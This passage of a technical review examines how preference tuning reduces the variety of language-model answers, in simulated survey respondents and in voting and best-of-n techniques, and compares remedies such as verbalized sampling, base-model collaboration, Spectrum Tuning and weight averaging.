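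Predictions narrow in this way whenever a method gives each person a best guess. Suppose people's backgrounds account for 19 per cent of the variance in their answers. A method that perfectly predicts the average answer for each background will produce predictions with only 19 per cent of the real variance, or 44 per cent of the real standard deviation. Such predictions are good for individuals but understate how much answers vary across the population. A narrow spread alone therefore doesn't show that tuning has damaged a model.

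With a statistical model, an analyst can often restore the missing spread by drawing from the predicted probabilities instead of taking the best guess. But Jang and colleagues were already drawing at random from GPT-4o's probabilities, and most of the answers still came out the same.

Ku and colleagues also edited the models internally to make them less prone to refusing requests. The spread of answers rose from 85 to 90 per cent of the real spread in one model, but fell from 84 to 76 per cent in another and from 67 to 45 per cent in the third. Safety training that teaches refusals is therefore not a general explanation for narrow answers. The edit doesn't undo the rest of preference tuning, so the test can't show what the rest contributes.

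### Personas that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of the variation in simulated answers comes from the persona. They created 14,000 simulated respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, each modelled on one participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed the participant's country, nine facts such as age and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real participants had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

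Suchecki and Florès used a regression to find how much of the variance in the answers the persona could predict. The figures are averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of the real answers set to 1:

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

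Gemini's total variance is not far from the real one, but it comes mostly from differences between personas, as in the simulated town where drivers all say 2 and non-drivers all say 8. Real people with similar profiles disagree far more. Repeating the questions didn't reproduce this disagreement. The variance between repeated runs of GPT-5-mini was only 12 per cent of the variance that the persona leaves unexplained in real people. Gemini ran at temperature 0, which may have removed some of its variation.

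The models leaned heavily on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. On support for reducing income differences, the persona's answer about equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers. For real people it accounted for 14 per cent, and their country mattered more. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential details for each question, GPT-5-mini's answers became, on average, more concentrated on one option.

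The average answers were also wrong, by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. When asked about their interest in politics, 80 per cent of Gemini's respondents and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's said "quite interested", compared with 33 per cent of real people. A fifth of real people said they weren't interested at all, but only about one in a thousand simulated respondents did. A larger simulated sample wouldn't reduce this error, because the simulated respondents share it.

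The models also did not predict individuals well. Their answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched person, while a regression on the same details would reach about 0.44. But the regression has the advantage of learning from thousands of real answers to the same question, and anyone who has those answers has little need for a simulated poll.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a similar exaggeration with four other tuned models. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. Some of the smaller excesses may be artefacts of sample size, because the study used only about 100 simulated respondents per question and thousands of real ones. With ten groups and 100 people, group membership appears to explain about 9 per cent of the variation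 even when it has no influence, so sample size can't account for the 67 per cent figure.

Chen and colleagues also show that correcting one kind of error may not correct another. They sometimes had a model play a particular person but give probabilities for all the options instead of a single answer. On the American questions, this cut the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real distributions from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. But it didn't consistently reduce the exaggeration of differences between groups, which a check of the overall distribution alone would have missed.

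Predictions tend to be less accurate for particular groups than for whole populations. In the SimBench tests, the five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting one group's answers. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

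Models don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. For education, the simulated difference was smaller than the real one (0.33 against 0.44). Perhaps models exaggerate most on political and moral questions, where the stereotypes are strongest.

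None of this establishes that preference tuning makes personas too decisive. Suchecki and Florès tested no base models, and they say their results don't show that RLHF is the cause. To test whether it is, researchers would have to give the same personas to a model before and after preference tuning, then divide the variance as in the table above.

### Which uses survive

The best-supported use is asking a large model for percentages to get a very rough estimate of how a population divides. On Pew's questions with two to four options, the open models' estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.20 on average. On a yes-or-no question, that is an error of 18 to 20 percentage points, which is small enough to tell broad agreement from a divided population but too large to predict a close vote. Jang and colleagues also warn that nobody can check such an estimate for a population that hasn't been surveyed.

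Accuracy also depends on the subject. In SimBench, models did best on stated opinions and worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulativeness and humour, even the leading models were often less accurate than a guess that split responses evenly across the answers. A simulated poll is therefore least reliable where people hold views that an assistant is trained not to express.

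Simulated respondents may also help to rank options. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Maier and colleagues (2025) on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The models wrote free-text reactions, and software converted these into ratings. The resulting rankings reached about 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability, which measures how consistently people give the same answers when asked again. A ranking depends only on the order of the average ratings, so an error that shifts every product's rating by the same amount does not change it.

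Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring the likely direction of an effect, trying out questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. The Lithuanian results support the first use, but only as a source of hypotheses. The models got the direction of many relationships right, but for four of the seven indirect effects tested, they produced a significant effect that didn't exist in the human data. A statistical model fitted to other employees' answers also reproduced the data about as well as the best language model, scoring 0.82 against 0.81, while the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

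Trying out a questionnaire on a model could reveal missing options or confusing instructions, although the European study didn't test this. It would be a poor way to choose the order of the options, because people tend to favour options near the start of a list, whereas the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested favoured the option labelled A even when it wasn't listed first.

Comparing segments is riskier than Suchecki and Florès suggest. Chen and colleagues asked which group a marketing team would target if it relied on simulated answers. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide and picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases. Small samples probably explain some of these mistakes, but a team should still ask a few dozen drivers and a few dozen non-drivers before acting on a simulated difference between them.

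The evidence is clearly against using simulated respondents to stand in for particular people or to study disagreement among people with similar backgrounds. Stronger models may not solve this. SimBench scores rose with model size, and today's best models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they may well describe populations better. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the most capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one.

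## Which remedies restore useful variety?

A remedy for sameness is useful if it makes the vote more accurate, the selected draft better, or the forecast or simulated poll closer to reality. But most studies measure variety and the quality of single answers, and only a few also measure the combined result.

### Raising the temperature

Jang and colleagues' test of stated odds showed that raising the temperature can restore little variety when GPT-4o gives one option a log-probability 14 higher than the other. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allowed, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of nearly 17.

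A temperature that high would distort answers that were already right. On a question where the model correctly gives 95–5, it would produce roughly 54–46. It would also make the model choose tokens that aren't among the options. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 25 below the top option. At temperature 1 they almost never appear, but at 16.5 only about one draw in 15,000 would pick either of the two options. A program can block the other tokens by allowing only the listed options, but the 95–5 question would still come out at roughly 54–46.

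Small increases in the error rate per token add up in longer texts. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, a 200-token answer has an 82 per cent chance of containing no bad tokens. If a higher temperature raises the risk to 1 per cent per token, that chance drops to 13 per cent.

Raising the temperature can even change which answer wins a vote, because it can change the ranking of whole answers while preserving the ranking of tokens at each step. Suppose a model starts the duck-egg problem in one of two equally likely ways. After the first opening, it reaches $18 with a probability of 60 per cent and each of forty different wrong answers with a probability of 1 per cent. After the second, it reaches $26 with a probability of 55 per cent and $28 with 45 per cent. Overall, $18 leads $26 by 30 per cent to 27.5. If temperature 2 is applied to the second step, the forty wrong answers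 become more likely and $18 falls to 8 per cent overall, while $26 stays at about 26 per cent and wins.

A modest increase in temperature can still help best-of-n selection on hard problems. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 school maths problems. Judging by their figures, a higher temperature improved the best-of-128 result on the hardest problems by about 6 per cent. The ordinary temperature of 1 worked best on easy and medium problems. A temperature of 1.2 did poorly in almost every case.

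### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of the decoder. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the sameness to raters' liking for typical text, proposed this procedure:

1. Ask the model for several answers in one reply, usually five, each with its probability. For the parking charge, the prompt might be "Give five replies a resident might make, with their probabilities."
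2. Draw one of the five at random, in proportion to the stated probabilities.
3. For more answers, make more calls instead of asking for a longer list, because quality falls when the list gets too long.

The idea is that a tuned model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. They drew 30 answers per prompt and measured the average distance in meaning, averaged over several models:

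| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did. But asking for a list without probabilities produced most of that gain, from 59 per cent for stories to 89 per cent for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities sometimes reduces coverage. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, it lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent, though it raised a small Llama model's from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent.

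The most relevant test for simulated respondents used real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of a small payment to charity. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations, choosing each reply from a verbalized list. This brought donations closer to the real ones than ordinary prompting did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the real conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the median donation than the fine-tuned model did. The simulated people still wrote in a more complicated style than real ones.

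In another test, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 maths problems for training a smaller model. The trained model scored 26.1 per cent on three maths benchmarks when GPT-4.1 wrote the problems one at a time, 30.5 per cent when it wrote them in plain lists and 32.7 per cent when it used verbalized sampling. The added variety therefore helped training, but the test did not measure whether it would help a vote.

### Why a list is not a set of independent attempts

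In separate calls, the probability of getting a particular set of answers is P(y₁) × P(y₂) × P(y₃) and so on. In a list, the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next, so the probability is

P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

This makes lists unsuitable for majority voting. If a model lists five different answers to the duck-egg problem, each gets one vote and none wins. Weighting the votes by the stated probabilities only returns the answer the model rated most likely, so the result depends on one judgement instead of five.

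For best-of-n with a reliable checker, the dependence between answers in a list can be an advantage. If the correct answer has a probability of 4 per cent, five separate samples include it only 18 per cent of the time. A list of five different answers has no repeats, so it may be more likely to include the correct one. But if the model misreads the problem at the start, the same mistake can affect the whole list.

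If a simulated poll draws all its residents from one list, any error in that list remains in the result. Suppose the support for the parking charge stated in each list varies between calls with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Drawing 500 residents from one list gives a result with a standard deviation of just over 10 points, almost all of it due to the variation between lists. Drawing 20 residents from each of 25 lists reduces this to about 3 points. Neither method removes an error that all the lists share.

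### Letting a base model write some of the words

Mixing models from different developers can cancel some of their errors in estimates and forecasts. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BACo, a method that instead combines a base model with its own tuned version within each answer.

A simple rule determines which model writes next. In the most successful version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. For other text, the base model writes whenever its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, which happens where many continuations are plausible. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

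The method tries to combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's higher-scoring answers. In ten answers per prompt, the base Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters expressed an average of 8.1 different meanings, compared with 2.6 for the tuned version. But the tuned model's answers received an average score of 7.6 from a reward model, compared with 1.3 for the base model's.

Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality for each method as they changed its settings, using 22 pairs of measures. The area under BACo's curve averaged 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the best rival method and 0.19 for the tuned model alone. The tuned model produced more of the best individual trade-offs than BACo (39 per cent against 33), mainly because its wording varied greatly at high temperature. For variety in meaning, BACo produced 41 per cent of the best trade-offs and the tuned model 29 per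 cent.

Four people also rated the answers. On prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, they found BACo's answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79 per cent of comparisons, and rated their quality at 4.0 out of 5, against 2.8 for the tuned model's. BACo's lead was smaller on ordinary chat prompts, where they found its answers more varied in 64 per cent of comparisons and rated their quality at 3.8, against 3.4.

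This makes BACo promising for someone choosing among drafts of a letter, though the raters didn't compare the best draft from each method. On school maths, BACo gave more varied answers at the same accuracy, but Wang and colleagues don't report voting results, and we can't tell from accuracy and variety whether the wrong answers agree. The method also needs a base model, which the leading companies rarely release. Replacing it with a second tuned model removed nearly all the benefit. When the threshold favours variety too strongly, answers sometimes stop early.

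### Rewarding unusual answers

Some researchers change preference tuning itself. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the usual DPO formula but chose the preference pairs differently. For each prompt, they sampled many answers and scored them with a reward model. They labelled the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as preferred and the most common of the low-scoring ones as rejected. They measured how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, how rare its words were, or by asking another language model.

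In the first test, a Llama model invented people with a name, a birthplace and a job. When both models trained on their own latest answers, the share of distinct values across 10,000 answers averaged 54 per cent with the new method and 9 per cent with DPO, and the quality scores were almost equal. When the task was to list five words to use in a story, the new method gave 75 per cent more variety than DPO but 6 per cent lower quality.

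The advantage shrank in finished stories. At the same setting, the stories built from those lists contained 15 per cent more distinct words than DPO's stories, and their quality was 2 per cent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test voting, best-of-n or simulated polls. Rewarding rarity would be the wrong aim for polls, because simulated respondents should match the real population, which has many nurses and few lighthouse keepers.

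Slocum and colleagues changed the training objective instead. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model has two effects: it keeps answers plausible under the reference, and it keeps the probabilities spread out. Writing out the penalty separates the two, so each can have its own weight:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The α term rewards spread and the β term rewards plausibility. When α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. The optimum is

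π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp[r(y)/α].

This is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α, so α/β works like a temperature that applies to whole answers. Unlike the decoder's temperature, it keeps their ranking. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer a friendly letter to a firm one, and the reference writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, the optimum depends on α as follows:

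| α | Whole-answer temperature | Odds of friendly to firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 |

Ordinary tuning turns an 80–20 preference into a log-odds gap of 13.9, about as large as the gap in GPT-4o's scores. Only α = 1 reproduces the raters' split, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffers at such high settings. They suggest that random disagreement in the preference data may be one reason. The formula suggests another possible reason, which is that the reference model does little to keep out nonsense at α = 1. If an answer is a million times less likely than a good one under the reference model, this lowers its relative probability after tuning by a factor of only about 4 (a million to the power 0.1).

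With a whole-answer temperature slightly above 1, the method improved best-of-128 on hard school maths problems by 10 per cent over DPO, and by 4 per cent over DPO with a higher decoder temperature. It matched DPO's result with 128 samples using only 84. On easy and medium problems, DPO was better. Chance may have inflated the 10 per cent, because Slocum and colleagues sorted these problems by how many samples they took to solve. But the method also did best on the hardest level of a second benchmark, whose difficulty levels were fixed in advance.

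The experiments didn't include voting, though the method could in principle help there. In the earlier example, three routes led to $18, and one route, more likely than any of those three, led to $26. Cubing each route's probability made the wrong answer, $26, win. A whole-answer temperature of 3 would undo the cubing and let $18 win again.

A related approach trains a model to switch between kinds of answer on request. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a user can get varied answers by changing a special token in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) also makes variety controllable and reports that this keeps solutions varied during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

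### Training on whole distributions

For simulated respondents, the most direct remedy is to train on how people answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a task description and then many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier outputs. Since the same description can precede many outputs, the model does best by giving each one a probability that matches how often it occurs.

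One of their tests came close to simulating a respondent. A model saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and predicted the next one. Sorensen and colleagues report the average negative log-probability of the real answer, which converts into a typical probability (a geometric mean). For Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the results were:

| Version | Typical probability of the real answer | Most likely answer correct |
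|---|---|---|
| Base | 22% | 42.1% |
| Google's tuned version | 1.7% | 40.4% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 26% | 42.6% |

The three versions were about equally good at picking the most likely answer, but Google's tuned version left too little probability for the other answers. Spectrum Tuning corrected this. Across five multiple-choice tasks and three model families, it gave the real answers more probability than the base model did in 14 of 15 comparisons. This supports its use for simulated polls, although the model in this test had seen some real answers from the person it was predicting, which a council polling imaginary residents wouldn't have.

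In the survey tests by Skobelev and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on human answers also brought variety close to human levels, given about 3,000 examples.

An easier remedy is to correct the model's probabilities afterwards, using questions with known results. If the true shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the model's probabilities are proportional to their cubes, taking cube roots and rescaling recovers the true shares. The correction requires the model's probabilities, not just a sample of its answers, because an option with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear among 500 simulated answers. If the model ranks the options in the wrong order, this correction won't fix the ranking.

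### Averaging an early and a late version

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied variety lost during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As SFT on maths problems went on, single answers kept improving, but pass@k began to fall. The remedy, known as WiSE-FT, takes the parameters of an early and a late version of the model and averages them:

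w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late.

This averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, an averaged 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did 5 to 7 per cent better than the late version when many samples were drawn, whether a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer. None of the other training remedies here comes with a direct test on majority voting.

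Pass@2 gives a simple explanation of how one model can improve on both counts. If a model's error rate on a problem is e, both attempts fail with probability e². Averaged over problems,

pass@2 = 1 − (mean of e)² − (variance of e).

A model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts is right, of 0.75. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on half the problems and 10 per cent on the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but the variance in accuracy across problems, 0.16, lowers pass@2 to 0.59. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the mean error but increased this variance, as the model became certain of its answers, including wrong ones. Averaging the parameters reduced both. A higher temperature reduced the variance but increased the mean error.

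Averaging also helped with a larger model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general reasoning data and averaged versions from the third and fifth passes through the data. The averaged model did better on the AIME 2024 competition problems, both on single answers and on pass@k. The experiments don't show whether averaging would also repair losses from DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

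### Training for best-of-n

Developers can also train a model for the procedure that users will apply to its answers. Standard RLHF improves the average answer, but someone who keeps the best of four drafts cares more about the chance that at least one is excellent. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models for best-of-n, in which a learned scorer picks one of n answers.

For each prompt, researchers drew 100 answers from the starting model and calculated u, the share of them that had a lower reward than a new answer. They then used exp(10u) as the new answer's reward in RLHF. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 55 times as much reward as moving one from the 50th to the 60th, so training concentrates on producing excellent answers.

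The InfAlign paper compared the best of four answers from each trained model with the best of four from the starting model, using a larger model to judge which was better. InfAlign won up to 3 per cent more often than the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent more often on summaries. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77 per cent of the time, which makes the smaller gain less certain. The best reward also depended on the number of answers sampled, and exp(5u) worked better for the best of two.

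InfAlign may increase variety if that raises the chance of an excellent draft, but variety isn't its aim. Balashankar and colleagues evaluated the answer selected from the drafts, which is the one the user receives.

### Can anything be fixed without retraining?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from one test, in which the Think models skipped their written reasoning, that lost variety can't be repaired without retraining. They kept the temperature fixed and didn't try lists, reworded prompts or combinations with a base model. Even skipping the reasoning made stories slightly more varied, raising the average distance in meaning by 0.046 from about 0.20.

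Several remedies restore some of the lost variety. Verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and BACo made answers more varied without any training. Asking GPT-4o for percentages, or varying the wording of its prompts, brought simulated polls closer to real ones. Still, it seems nobody has found a setting or prompt that fully restores the lost variety for every use.

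Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to take their SFT examples from more than one or two teacher models. Variety recovered in the Instruct route, which supports this advice. They also suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, could reverse some of the narrowing from DPO. The evidence for this is weak. Both Olmo 3 routes used such training, and variety rose slightly in one but fell slightly in the other. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with several equally good strategies, standard reinforcement learning without the penalty ends up using only one.

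### Which remedy suits which technique

| Technique | Remedies with a measured benefit | Result | Plausible but untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Averaging early and late versions | 5–7% better on MATH500 | Whole-answer temperature |
| Best-of-n with a reliable checker | Whole-answer temperature; a higher decoder temperature | 10% and about 6% better than DPO on hard maths with 128 samples | Lists of different answers |
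| Best-of-n with a learned scorer | InfAlign; averaging early and late versions | Up to 3–8% more wins; 5–7% better on MATH500 | BACo, verbalized sampling, diverse preference optimization |
| Forecast ensembles | Recalibration on past events; mixing models | Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 with recalibration | Spectrum Tuning |
| Simulated respondents | Asking for percentages; varying the prompt | GPT-4o's distance from real polls cut from 0.46 to 0.22 and 0.36 | Correcting probabilities with known survey results |
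| Simulated respondents, with human data for training | Spectrum Tuning; fine-tuning on about 3,000 answers | More probability on real answers than the base model in 14 of 15 tests; variety within 10% of human levels | Combining either with varied prompts |
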